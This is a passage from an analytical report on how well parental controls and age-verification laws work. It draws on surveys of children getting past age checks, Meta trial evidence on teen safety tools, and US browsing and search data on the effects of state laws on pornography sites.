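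The quality of the studies is a bigger problem than their number. Twenty of the 30 were surveys like those described above, in which it is similarly hard to tell cause from effect. Only one was an experiment, and three followed families over time. In an Australian boys' school, pupils saw much less pornography after the school introduced a control app, but the school had also begun teaching media literacy and punishing pupils more severely for viewing pornography on its network. A US study of girls who had suffered maltreatment found that parents' attention to online safety was associated with less exposure to sexual content, but control software alone was not.

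The clearest warning about parental controls comes from a Latvian study, in which children whose parents used them were more likely to show compulsive internet use a year later. The researchers attributed this to overly strict parenting. Following the children over time helps establish whether the controls or the compulsive use came first, but parents may start using controls when they notice a habit forming, before a questionnaire would detect it.

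Some of the "no change" studies documented how easily children could bypass the tools, but not how often they did. Stoilova and colleagues found no study that compared parents' reasons for using a control with what it achieved. They concluded that the evidence does not support parental controls as a stand-alone measure, though controls may help in families that also talk about what children do online.

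### How few families switch them on

Stoilova and colleagues cite a survey of European parents of 9- to 16-year-olds in which 11% used parental controls in Lithuania, 24% in Germany and about a third in Norway, Poland and Spain. In a separate survey covering the Philippines, South Africa, Albania, Montenegro and Italy, the share was below 3% in every country. The British figure, 49% of carers with a filter in 2018, is unusually high, and providers in Britain had themselves begun to switch filters on.

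The effort of setting up parental controls is one reason some households go without them. For *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?*, the British family-safety organisation Parent Zone timed how long it took to activate every safety tool on eight popular services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The average was 79 minutes per service, or more than ten hours for all eight. Some of that work would not last, since 29% of the tools had changed in the previous year.

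Many parents also doubt that the tools work. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents' Exposure* summarises earlier research from Australia, the UK and the US, in which very few parents had used internet filters. A key reason was the belief that young people could easily bypass them. This belief lowers *c*, whatever the true value of *b*. In focus groups for the UK government's *Parental Media Literacy*, parents of older children relied more on communication, partly out of respect for the children's autonomy. Controls may therefore be rarest among the teenagers who spend the most time online.

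### Instagram's opt-in tools

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had measured the uptake of its safety tools for years, and some of the figures became public in 2026. A coalition of 29 US states had sued the company over harm to children, and four of the cases went to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Lawyers showed the jury documents about two opt-in tools that teenagers could set for themselves. Take a Break reminds users to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode silences notifications at night. According to *Meta touted its teen safety tool* (2026), an AFP report published by SBS, 1.8% had adopted Take a Break and 8.7% Quiet Mode.

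A former Meta data scientist gave an even lower figure for Take Break. He testified that between 0.165% and 0.2% of teenagers used it properly, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026). This figure and the earlier one probably measure different things, since some teenagers will have switched the reminders on and then ignored them. Meta's lawyers replied that even these percentages amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

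When Meta launched the feature in 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. The claim left out how few had set them. With an uptake of 1.8%, fewer than two teenagers in a hundred had the protection. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes Mosseri's explanation to the court: "Most teens didn't want it." Circumvention matters little for a control like this, since hardly anyone turned it off and almost everyone who disliked it had never turned it on.

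Teenagers choose whether to use Take a Break, so its uptake is a poor guide to the uptake of controls that parents set. Instagram also has parental controls, but Mosseri could not recall in court whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts that had them switched on. If a company reports that such controls exist but not what share of accounts use them, outsiders cannot estimate *c*.

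The trial also produced evidence that low uptake was partly a design decision. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that the team had wanted a feature switched on by default for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on than one they have to turn on. (One agency's report identified the feature as Take a Break, another's as Quiet Mode.) Management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). If the company expected the default to noticeably reduce use of its products, it presumably did not expect most teenagers to switch the feature straight off.

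Meta made Take a Break a default setting after it introduced Teen Accounts, a set of protections for teenage users, in 2024. Mosseri testified that usage had since "significantly improved". Turning a feature on by default increases its usage almost by definition, so a more useful figure would be how many teenagers close the app when the reminder appears. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the jury that Take a Break was "designed to fail".

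Defaults for teenagers also do not apply to anyone the service does not treat as a teenager. In Ortutay's *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026), Béjar accuses Meta of avoiding the question of whether users were under 13.

### Supervision and compulsive use

Meta studied parental supervision with the University of Chicago in Project MYST, another piece of internal research. Details emerged in February 2026 at a separate trial in Los Angeles, where a young woman known as KGM said that social media had addicted her as a child. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reports that the project found supervision, including time limits and restricted access, had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were less able to regulate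 their use.

The finding does not show that parental controls do nothing. Compulsive use means finding it hard to stop, and a time limit can cut use by an hour a day without making it easier to stop. The finding may also be distorted in the same way as the filter surveys. If the parents of compulsive users are the most likely to impose limits, comparing supervised and unsupervised teenagers will make the limits look less effective than they are. The result for stressed teenagers is harder to explain away, and it fits the distinction between casual and determined users.

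Meta has since agreed to a stricter version of this idea. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a settlement, proposed by Meta and the states in late August 2026, that would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. According to Newsday, teenagers would need a parent's permission to lift the daily limit, and an independent auditor would assess how Meta applied the measures. Parents would no longer have to find and switch on a setting, so coverage should rise sharply among accounts that Meta recognises as belonging to teenagers.

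The limits would give those teenagers a reason to use an account that Meta does not recognise, and many already have more than one. In Ofcom's 2025 report, 56% of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile on social media, a messaging app or a video-sharing service had more than one. Of those with more than one, 23% kept a profile just for their parents or family to see.

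## What children say about getting around age checks

The direct way to find out how many children got around a control is to ask them, because comparing filtered and unfiltered homes cannot show this. BMG Research did so for the UK government in May 2026, ten months after the Online Safety Act's main child-safety duties took effect. It surveyed 11- to 17-year-olds from online panels. In about nine out of ten cases, a parent answered some questions first and then handed the device to the child.

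Of all the children, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, 14% had tried and failed, and 43% had never tried. Success was less common among 11- and 12-year-olds (28%) than among older children (43%), both because fewer of the youngest had tried and because more of those who tried had failed. Among children who had tried, 64% of 11- and 12-year-olds had succeeded at least once, compared with 80% of 16- and 17-year-olds. A child who failed nine times and then succeeded counts as a success, so these figures are not success rates per attempt.

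The survey's other large figure is the 53% who had deliberately chosen a service to avoid an age check or get an easy one. This is a poor measure of displacement, which requires that a control turned the child away from another service. Games were the most common choice, and only 21% of the children who had picked a service because it had no check were looking for adult content. BMG Research acknowledges that some children may have been thinking of sites that don't need an age check.

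### Which checks they got past

Most of the age checks children encounter are weak. In the BMG survey, 57% had ticked a box to confirm their age and 56% had typed in a birth date, while 45% had encountered a stronger check, such as facial age estimation (26%) or uploading government ID (17%). Children can tell weak checks from strong ones. Of those who had encountered an ID check, 86% thought it effective at keeping out people their age, whereas 54% of those who had encountered a tick box thought it ineffective.

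The most common way past a check was to pretend to be someone old enough, which 24% of all children had done. Ten percent had used settings or tools that made them appear to be in a different country, and 8% had found some other way, such as using another person's account. Some children had used more than one method. Of those who pretended to be older, 71% found it easy.

BMG Research concludes that most of the circumvention children reported involved self-declaration. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, agrees in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online*, a collection of comments for journalists, and thinks the main problem is that too many services have yet to adopt effective checks. They are probably right, but the survey's counts do not prove it. In the same collection, Junade Ali of the Institution of Engineering and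 Technology reports from the survey's data tables that 301 of the 890 children who had got around a check, about a third, said they had given a false birth date. The question was optional and many children skipped it, so the true share could be well over half.

If the law requires a strong age check and a service accepts a typed birth date, the service is noncompliant, and a child who enters a false date has had little to circumvent. But many birth-date checks enforce a minimum age that the service chose itself, typically 13. Ofcom notes that the Online Safety Act does not require services to set such a limit, or to use highly effective age assurance to enforce one. A 12-year-old who lies about their age to join a social network has therefore circumvented a check that the Act allows to be weak.

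### Why the headline figures differ

*The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, gives a similarly high figure of 32%. That is the share of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 who said in a September 2025 survey that they had got past an age check in the previous two months. Ofcom's figures are far lower. In its annual media survey, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got around a highly effective check in the past year. In a separate Ofcom survey from March 2026, the first of two waves, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach age-restricted features or content meant for older people (*Experiences of Age Assurance, Use of VPNs*, 2026).

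| Survey | Ages | Period covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever | Getting past any age check, including a tick box or birth date | 39% |
| Internet Matters | 9–16 | Two months | Any of a list of methods, including false birth dates and borrowed logins or devices | 32% |
| BMG Research | 11–17 | Ever | Using location-changing settings or tools to get past a check | 10% |
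| Ofcom, media survey | 13–17 | One year | Getting around checks such as a face scan, photo ID or credit card | 5% |
| Ofcom, VPN survey | 11–17 | Six months | Using a VPN for older people's content or age-restricted features | 5% |

Ofcom's first figure leaves out the youngest children, who circumvent least, so its age range cannot explain why it is so low. The period covered explains some of the gap with BMG, which still counts a 17-year-old who lied about a birth date at 11. Most of the gap probably comes from how Ofcom's question described an age check. Its examples were credit card details, photo ID and face scans, so a child who had only typed a false birth date had little reason to say yes.

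Internet Matters found that 29% of children aged 12 and under had got past a check in the past two months, although its sample included 9- and 10-year-olds. BMG found that 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had ever done so. The Internet Matters figure should also be much lower than BMG's because it covers two months rather than a child's whole life, so the two surveys must have been counting different things.

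The most likely explanation is that Internet Matters showed children a list of methods, which included using someone else's login (9%) or device (8%), even a parent's or sibling's. A 10-year-old who watches videos on their father's tablet might select the device option but not tell BMG that they had "got around" an age check. Children also tend to report older events as recent, and Internet Matters warns that some may have been thinking of earlier months.

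False birth dates were the most common method in this survey too, used by 13% of all children. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* objects to counting them as a failure of age assurance. The trade body has an interest in that distinction, but the distinction matters because a regulator can remedy false birth dates by requiring a better check, while borrowed documents and logins would remain a problem even if every service had one.

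### How many got past a strong check

The BMG survey allows a rough estimate of how many children have deceived a strong check. Of the 24% who had pretended to be old enough, 11% said they had used a parent's or relative's ID, 5% someone else's ID, and 6% altered images or a disguise. If no child did more than one of these, they add up to 22% of the pretenders:

0.24 × (0.11 + 0.05 + 0.06) ≈ 0.053

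About 5% of all children reported spoofing, or somewhat fewer if some used several of these methods. This matches Ofcom's 5%, so the two surveys can agree even though the headline figure in one was 39%.

The BMG and Ofcom figures match less closely than they appear to, because BMG's covers a child's whole life and Ofcom's covers one year. The percentages for ID and disguises also come from the optional question, and BMG Research does not state whether they are shares of all the pretenders or only of those who answered. If a third of the pretenders skipped the question and half of those who skipped it had used a borrowed ID or a disguise, the total would be 7.5% of all children instead of 5.3%. Children who had done something more serious may well be more likely to skip the question.

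The estimate also leaves out location masking, which can avoid a strong check. Adding the 10% of children who had used location-changing tools brings the total to between 10% and 15%, depending on how many children were in both groups. Not all of the children who used these tools were avoiding a strong check. Asked about the last time they used one, 35% said they had wanted adult content, and the same share said they had wanted an online game. The total still excludes children who used an account that an adult had already verified, because BMG grouped borrowed accounts with other miscellaneous methods.

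Internet Matters found more spoofing than this calculation suggests. In its survey, 6% of children had used someone else's ID in the previous two months and 3% had passed a face check with a random photo, so 6% to 9% had done at least one of these, depending on how many had done both. Internet Matters gave children a list of methods, which may have prompted admissions that BMG's open question did not. Together, the three surveys suggest that between 5% and 10% of children have spoofed a strong check.

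Only 45% of the children in BMG's sample had faced a strong check, so 5.3% of all children is about 12% of those who had the opportunity to get around one. That share may change as strong checks spread. More children will have a reason to try, but those who have not yet faced a strong check may be less determined than those who have.

Some children pass age checks without trying to deceive anyone. In a focus group, a 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that a face scan on Roblox, a gaming platform, had placed him at 15, so he was now chatting to older people than he should. Other children stop when they meet a check. Of those asked to prove their age, 34% chose not to finish the process. Some said it was too much effort, and others realised that the content was for older people. Counts of children who got past the checks don't include this group.

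Stories about determined children attract more attention. Fortune's *gen alpha using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (2026) took its headline from findings by Internet Matters, in which a mother said she caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil. The software judged him to be 15. The survey has no separate figure for makeup use.

### VPNs, predicted and actual

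Researchers expected VPNs to be a serious loophole well before the British duties took effect. Neil Thurman and Fabian Obster surveyed British 16- and 17-year-olds for *The regulation of internet pornography* (2021) and found that 46% had used a VPN or Tor, a browser that hides a user's location. More of these teenagers had seen pornography on social media than on pornography sites, so a law aimed only at the sites would have missed much of it. Thurman and colleagues drew on a survey of French teenagers in *Lessons from France on the regulation of Internet pornography* (2022) to argue that displacement, circumvention and narrow legal scope could limit the effect of a similar law in France.

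These surveys measured how many teenagers had the means to get around a location-based check. Far fewer have since reported using a VPN for that purpose. In the BMG survey, 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds had ever used a VPN, and among users of all ages the most common reason was to keep their activity private (30%). Only 22% of users said they used one to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games, which BMG Research puts at 7% of all children. The 10% figure comes from a later question in the same survey, which asked whether children had ever used location-changing tools to get past a check.

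Other surveys also found that only a minority of children use VPNs for any purpose. The charity Childnet found in late 2025 that 21% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used one. The most common reasons were staying safe online and protecting their privacy, given by 38% of users, according to Ofcom. In Ofcom's own survey, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past six months. Internet Matters found that 7% of all children had used one to get past an age check, which is about a fifth of those who had bypassed a check. Ofcom's report mistakenly describes the 7% as a share of the children who had bypassed checks.

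The figures are different for teenagers who want pornography. In an Ofcom survey of people who had viewed it online, 77% of the 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some point, as had 87% of those in that age group who planned to keep viewing it. This is the selection problem again, and figures for either this group or all teenagers are a poor estimate for the other.

Children also use VPNs to get around filters. Among those who used one to reach particular websites, apps or games, 40% said their school or home network had blocked what they wanted. They make up roughly 3% of all 11- to 17-year-olds. This fits the earlier finding that circumvention by technically skilled teenagers does not explain why filters appear to make so little difference.

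### Confession, boasting and a parent in the room

All these figures depend on what children are willing to admit. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told the Science Media Centre that children were unlikely to admit dodging age checks when asked just after a parent had handed them the phone. Ekaterina Hertog of the Oxford Internet Institute also thought the true rates could be higher. Ofcom warns that both of its 5% figures may be too low for the same reason, and part of its media survey was done face to face, which makes it harder to admit to something.

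There is some evidence that children conceal VPN use. In the BMG survey, 4% of all children said they had used location-changing tools to get past a check, but had not reported ever using a VPN when asked earlier. BMG Research suggests that they may have felt reassured by the wording of the later question, which stressed that nobody would share their individual answers. Concealment probably doesn't explain every case, since some children had changed the region settings on a device or app instead of using a VPN.

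However, in 14% of families, the child reported getting past a check and the parent was unaware of it. A parent's involvement did not stop these children from admitting it, though it may have stopped others.

The survey also allows an unplanned test of whether a parent's involvement discouraged honest answers. A group of 217 respondents aged 16 and 17 answered directly, without a parent going first. The counts that Ali published imply that about 26% of them had ever used a VPN, compared with about a third of the 16- and 17-year-olds whose parents had answered first. If a parent's involvement strongly discouraged honesty, the teenagers answering alone should have reported more VPN use. This test is weak because BMG recruited the two groups differently and using a VPN is less embarrassing than beating an age check.

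Ali used the same counts to correct one of the report's conclusions. BMG Research wrote that 16- and 17-year-olds were particularly likely to use a VPN without a parent reporting one in the household, at 15% compared with 9% of all children. More than half of the teenagers in that 15% had no parent in the survey, so no parent could have reported a VPN. Among 16- and 17-year-olds whose parent did answer, the rate was 9%, the same as for all children.

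Children may also exaggerate. In BMG's full results, 5% of all children said they had got past a check but then chose none of the methods offered, not even "another way". They make up about one in eight of the children who reported success. Some were probably unwilling to explain how they did it, while others may have misunderstood the first question or falsely claimed success. Not counting any of their reports would lower the share of children who reported success from 39% to about 34%.

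These errors probably affect the two kinds of circumvention differently. Typing a false birth date is so ordinary that children have little reason to hide it, though some may not remember it as getting around a check. Using a parent's passport without permission is harder to admit with that parent nearby. Under-reporting is therefore likely to be worse for spoofing, so 5% is better treated as a low estimate. If half of the children who had spoofed a check did not report it, the true figure would be about 10%.

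The surveys that agree are not all independent either. Internet Matters thanks BMG Research in *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026), the main report from the survey behind its 32% figure, which suggests that the same company collected both sets of data. Tracked browsing and counts of VPN app users do not depend on children's honesty, but they have gaps too.

### Who teaches them, and which parents help

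Children mostly learn how to get around age checks from one another. Of the children BMG asked who had succeeded, half had learned from friends their own age, and 59% from friends their own age or older. A third had learned from online videos, social media posts or forums, and 21% had worked it out for themselves. Those who wanted adult content were less likely to have worked it out alone (14%) and more likely to have used online videos (28%).

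One in ten had learned from a parent or guardian, which is about 4% of all children. Parents report helping much more often. Internet Matters found that 17% of parents had helped their child get past an age check and another 9% had allowed it or turned a blind eye. The two surveys asked different questions, and a parent can help a child past a check without teaching the child how to do it. One 12-year-old girl said that her mother had held her own ID up to the camera so that the girl could broadcast live on TikTok.

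Parents told Internet Matters that they helped children get around age checks only when they believed the activity was safe, for example because they had played the game themselves. But the verified status may unlock far more than the game or feature the parent had in mind.

### What happened afterwards, and what might stop them

Just over half of the children who had got past an age check (51%) told BMG Research that they had seen at least one kind of harmful content afterwards, which amounts to 20% of all children. The rate was highest among 13- to 15-year-olds, at 58%. Children see much of the same material without getting past a check, so these figures don't show how much harm circumvention causes.

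A follow-up question helps separate the two. Among children who had got past a check and had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months, 35% had seen it only after getting past a check, 20% only without getting past one, and 45% both ways. If every check had held, about two-thirds of these children would still have seen some. The share exposed only after getting past a check was lower for hateful content (13%) and contact from unknown adults (29%). Much of this exposure is in the formula's uncovered share, 1 − *c*, so stopping circumvention would not reduce it.

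Among children who had got past an age check, 67% of those who currently used a VPN had seen harmful content afterwards, compared with 43% of those who never used one. This does not show that VPNs led children to the content. Ali told the Science Media Centre that the VPN group includes anyone who used a VPN for any purpose and had got past a check by any method. Woodward added that children who want restricted content are more likely to get a VPN in the first place.

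BMG asked the children who had got around an age check what might make them less likely to do it again. The most common answers were checks that are harder to get around (44%), the risk of a permanent account ban (40%) and a message to their parents if they tried (39%). None of these reached half, although the report's summary describes them as the choices of "a large majority". Twelve percent said that nothing on the list would stop them. This group, around 4% or 5% of all children, is the survey's closest measure of how many users are determined to get around the checks.

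In these answers, children who had mostly got past weak checks were making predictions about hypothetical ones, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Two of the top three answers do not depend on detecting age better. Telling parents would often give them no new information, since the parent already knew in nearly two-thirds of the families where a child had got past a check.

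## Browsing panels and search data after US state age-verification laws

Browsing records capture visits that people might not admit to. The most detailed records on age checks come from the United States, where states passed similar laws at different times and the largest pornography sites reacted in opposite ways. Researchers could therefore compare people in states where access had just changed with people in states where it had not. They tracked adults, so the results are only indirect evidence about teenagers.

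### The laws and how sites responded

Louisiana's law was the first to take effect, in January 2023. It covers websites on which more than a third of the material is "harmful to minors", a legal category that includes most pornography. These sites must verify that visitors are adults, using a digital ID card or a commercial age-check system. Other states copied the law with small changes. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) counted 25 states with active laws in January 2026, 16 of which explicitly require government-issued ID. By November the count had reached 27, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025.

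Pornhub, the largest pornography site, has blocked all visitors in most of these states instead of checking their ages. This satisfies the law because the site then shows nothing to minors. The exceptions are Louisiana, where Pornhub uses an outside company to verify ages, and Ohio, where it argues the law does not apply to it. The next two largest video sites, XVideos and XNXX, share a Czech owner and kept operating without age checks.

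*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) suggests two reasons for the difference. States were unsure whether they could sue foreign companies. Pornhub, which is also foreign-owned but better known, had already been through a scandal over child abuse material and wanted to avoid another.

Many smaller sites ignored the laws too. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* searched the million most popular websites for software from 30 age-check companies, visiting them from Texas and Georgia in August 2025. It found the software on fewer than 15% of the sites that label themselves as adult. The true share is probably higher, since the method could miss checks that appear only at login.

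### Tracking half a million devices

Brown and colleagues used data from Comscore, a company that compensates people, often with free software, for letting it record their browsing. Their sample covers about 550,000 phones and computers from January 2022 to December 2024. Comscore locates each device by the panel member's details rather than its internet connection, so a visit made through a VPN still counts towards the user's home state.

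The study uses stacked difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly time on Pornhub falls from ten minutes to five in Utah after the block, and from ten to nine over the same weeks in states without one. A one-minute fall would probably have happened in Utah anyway, so the method attributes the other four minutes to the block. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for each of 15 states, from 16 weeks before access changed to eight weeks after, and pooled the results. They compared each state only with states that had no block during those weeks, because people still adjusting to an earlier block would have distorted the comparison.

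They dated each change from when Pornhub blocked access in the state, if it did, because a law's official start date can be misleading. Texas's law was due to take effect in September 2023, but Pornhub stayed open there during a legal challenge and left in March 2024, after the state sued its owner, Aylo. Kellogg (2026), in *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*, reports that Pornhub left Missouri because of rules issued by the attorney general, before the legislature's law took effect in August 2026.

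Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most used pornography sites. The average is low because two-thirds of devices in the sample never visited a pornography site. Brown and colleagues counted a site as compliant if it had introduced any restriction, whether a block or an age check. The table covers the second month after access changed. The rows for the two groups of other sites are calculated from the study's totals.

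| Sites | Minutes a week before | Change | Minutes a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other compliant sites | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| XVideos | 0.97 | +0.32 | 1.29 |
| XNXX | 0.78 | +0.16 | 0.94 |
| Other noncompliant sites | 0.54 | +0.01 | 0.55 |
| **All 25** | **4.68** | **−0.49** | **4.19** |

Almost half of the time, 2.29 minutes, was already spent on sites that never complied, so the laws gave those users no reason to change. Of the 2.39 minutes spent on compliant sites, 1.41 (59%) stayed there, 0.49 (21%) moved to noncompliant sites and 0.49 (21%) stopped. More viewing escaped the laws through noncompliance than through circumvention and displacement combined.

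Total time spent on all pornography sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, fell by 8% (margin of error about 5% to 11%). Brown and colleagues found no sign that people moved to sites outside the top 25. Time on Reddit and TikTok, which also carry some sexual material, may have risen, but by less than half of the lost viewing time.

The study follows people for only eight weeks, a short time to judge a permanent law. Total time fell more than twice as much in the second month as in the first.

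### How much of the remaining time involved VPNs

Brown and colleagues could not see whether anyone was using a VPN, so they inferred it from the time that people in blocked states still spent on compliant sites. This is reasonable for Pornhub, because a person in Utah who spends ten minutes there has probably masked their location. Some of the time has other explanations, such as people looking at the block notice or Comscore placing devices in the wrong state. When the researchers kept only the areas where the state was more certain, the share of Pornhub time that continued fell from 46% to 40%.

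The inference is much weaker for the other compliant sites, which kept 78% of their browsing time. Some of them used age checks instead of blocks, so an adult who passed the check would look the same in the data as one who used a VPN. Brown and colleagues expect such cases to be unimportant because Pornhub accounted for "the vast majority" of time on compliant sites, but its share was 59% by their own figures.

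The timing of the site classification could matter even more. The researchers classified sites partly from news reports and partly by trying to open them in May 2026, 17 months after the browsing data end. A site that added an age check in 2025 could therefore count as compliant in 2023, and people who visited it freely that year would appear to have circumvented the check.

The study's headline finding is that 30 of every 100 hours on the top sites continued through VPNs. The figure for Pornhub alone, about 14 of every 100, is firmer, but it still includes Louisiana, where adults could reach Pornhub by proving their age.

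Other gaps in the data could push the estimate up. Comscore does not record private browsing windows, which many people use for pornography. People who let a company record their browsing are probably less concerned about privacy than most, so they may be less likely to have a VPN. Computers make up 87% of the sample, but Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

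The accounting formula shows what these results would mean for harm if the target users behaved like the adults in the panel. Coverage, *c*, is about 0.5. Of the covered time, about 0.6 continued on the same sites (*b*), 0.2 moved elsewhere (*d*) and 0.2 stopped (*a*). If every hour is equally harmful, the harm remaining is

1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.9

so the laws remove about 10% of the harm. If an hour on the substitute sites is twice as harmful as an hour was before, the sum becomes

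1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.2 × 2) = 1

and the benefit disappears. At three times as harmful, total harm rises by 10%.

The break-even point does not depend on how much of the remaining time really involved VPNs. As long as time that continued on the same site is as harmful as before, only the stopped time and the moved time matter:

**break-even *r* = 1 + *a* ÷ *d***

The moved time and the stopped time were equal in this study, which gives 2. If the moved time stays fixed and the stopped time varies across the margin of error for all sites, the result ranges from about 1.6 to 2.4.

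Masking a location may also carry risks. Ford (2025) warns in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* that many free VPNs contain malware or leak data. If these risks made continued viewing 10% more harmful, the break-even point would drop from 2 to 1.7.

Nobody has measured whether the substitute sites are twice as harmful. Ford, chief economist at the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, argues that people looking for alternatives may find sites without the major platforms' moderation, and mentions scams and films of real killings. He offers no measurements, and the panel data do not show this shift, since almost all of the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, which are also major platforms.

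Some evidence suggests that Pornhub became more tightly controlled than its competitors. After a 2020 *New York Times* column about child abuse material, it removed every video from unverified uploaders. A 2026 study by Madio and colleagues, as summarised by Brown and colleagues, found that the removal sent visitors to competing sites. Some of those visitors presumably wanted videos that Pornhub no longer carried, which would mean the competitors had looser rules. This does not establish how much illegal material the competitors host.

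Pornhub's own record is poor. In November 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement with survivors of child sex trafficking and abuse, who allege that the site profited from the crimes against them (Law360, *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*). A review by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, found mixed evidence on whether age checks drive people to less safe services.

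A factor of two is hard to reach if most of the content is similar. Suppose 2% of viewing on the original site is of material ten times as harmful as the rest. Such material would have to make up about 15% of viewing on a substitute for the average hour there to be twice as harmful. That is possible for an unmoderated site that specialises in extreme content, but less likely for a large general one. On this evidence, displacement probably reduced the benefit of the laws without cancelling it.

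The 10% reduction in harm is probably too high for teenagers, because it counts only pornography sites and the laws mostly exempt social media. Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of American teenagers who had sought out pornography, in which 44% viewed it weekly on pornography sites and 38% on social media. If social media accounted for, say, 40% of a teenager's exposure, coverage would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and the reduction in harm from 10% to 6%.

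### What people searched for

Several researchers have studied the same laws using Google's published index of how often people in each state search for a term. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would have been without the law. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

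The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) used synthetic controls to estimate what would have happened without the laws. This method combines states without a law into an artificial comparison state whose searches had matched those of the state with the law. The researchers registered their plan in advance, then varied choices such as the start date and the statistical method, producing 800 estimates for each search term. The direction of the result held in 81% of the estimates for VPNs and in at least 98% for the other terms. The exceptions all came from analyses that counted from the day a law passed, when nothing had yet changed for users.

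The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub outweighs the 48.1% rise for XVideos because Pornhub had attracted about three times as many searches. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the laws, there would be 147 and 148 afterwards. The combined total would fall from 400 to 295, or by about a quarter.

The 23.6% figure is a rise in searches, not the share of users who got a VPN. The index scores each week relative to the term's busiest week, which is set to 100, so it does not show how many searches there were. A 23.6% rise could mean 236 extra searches a week in a state that had 1,000, or 23,600 in a state that had 100,000. One person may search five times before choosing a VPN, while someone who already has one for work need not search at all. The index also does not record searchers' ages.

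VPNs also distort the index directly. Google infers a search's location from the internet connection, so if someone in Texas uses a VPN to appear to be in California, their searches for Pornhub count as Californian. The index for Texas then falls, although the person may be watching as much as before. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for the two sites closely followed worldwide visits to them, but that check does not address this problem because masking a location does not change a worldwide total.

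Ford's study covers a longer period, with searches up to September 2025. VPN searches jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and stayed higher than expected for about 20 weeks before fading. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and remained about 25% higher. VPN searches may have faded because people who already had a VPN no longer needed to look for one, but the decline is equally consistent with people giving up. The lasting rise in searches for free pornography fits displacement better, because people may keep looking for new sites.

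In a 2026 working paper described by Brown and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues compared visits to 24 popular pornography sites in five states with laws and ten without. They also found that people moved from compliant to noncompliant sites while total visits fell. If their traffic data place visitors by internet connection, as such data often do, some of that fall comes from people using VPNs. The panel avoids this problem, and its 8% is the best available estimate of how much viewing stopped among adults.

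### A block is not an age check

Most of these results describe what happened when Pornhub blocked everyone, including adults. Adults can pass an age check and continue to the site, but when the site is blocked they have to mask their location, use another site or stop. Blocks should therefore cause more circumvention and displacement among adults than age checks do.

Louisiana is a useful comparison because Pornhub stayed open there behind an ID check. In the preprint by Lang and colleagues, searches for Pornhub fell about as much in Louisiana as they did on average across the states with laws, and searches for XVideos rose nearly as much. Searches for VPNs did not clearly rise. One state is weak evidence, but the pattern fits what one would expect if most people avoid an ID check much as they avoid a block, while those who most want the site prove their age instead of getting a VPN.

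An experiment supports the idea that ID checks deter most adults. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 1,635 adults to a supposed study of romantic film clips with adult themes. Before showing any clips, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a realistic but fake age check. Of those assigned each check, 99% ticked a box, 86% completed an email-based check and 51% completed a face scan. Only 23% to 27% completed a standard government ID check, and promises to delete the data made no significant difference. Adding a liveness test lowered the figure to 18%.

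People may try harder to reach a site they already use than to watch film clips in a study, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The Free Speech Coalition's *Appendix* gives an even lower figure, quoting the French site Tukif as saying that fewer than 5% of visitors who reached its age check completed it. The coalition is the pornography industry's trade group and has fought these laws in court.

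The choice of verification method also affects how many adults lose access. Ford estimates that American adults who watch pornography outnumber the teenagers who seek it out by 25 to one. If a law deterred the same share of both groups, the benefit to each teenager would have to be at least as great as the combined loss to 25 adults to justify it. A method that most adults were willing to use would make the law much easier to defend.

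### Two clues about minors

A block and an ID check differ less for teenagers than for adults, because a teenager cannot honestly pass either. Teenagers have more ways to get around a check, such as borrowing an ID. But a block gives adults in the state a reason to get a VPN, and a teenager might use the device of a parent or older sibling who has one.

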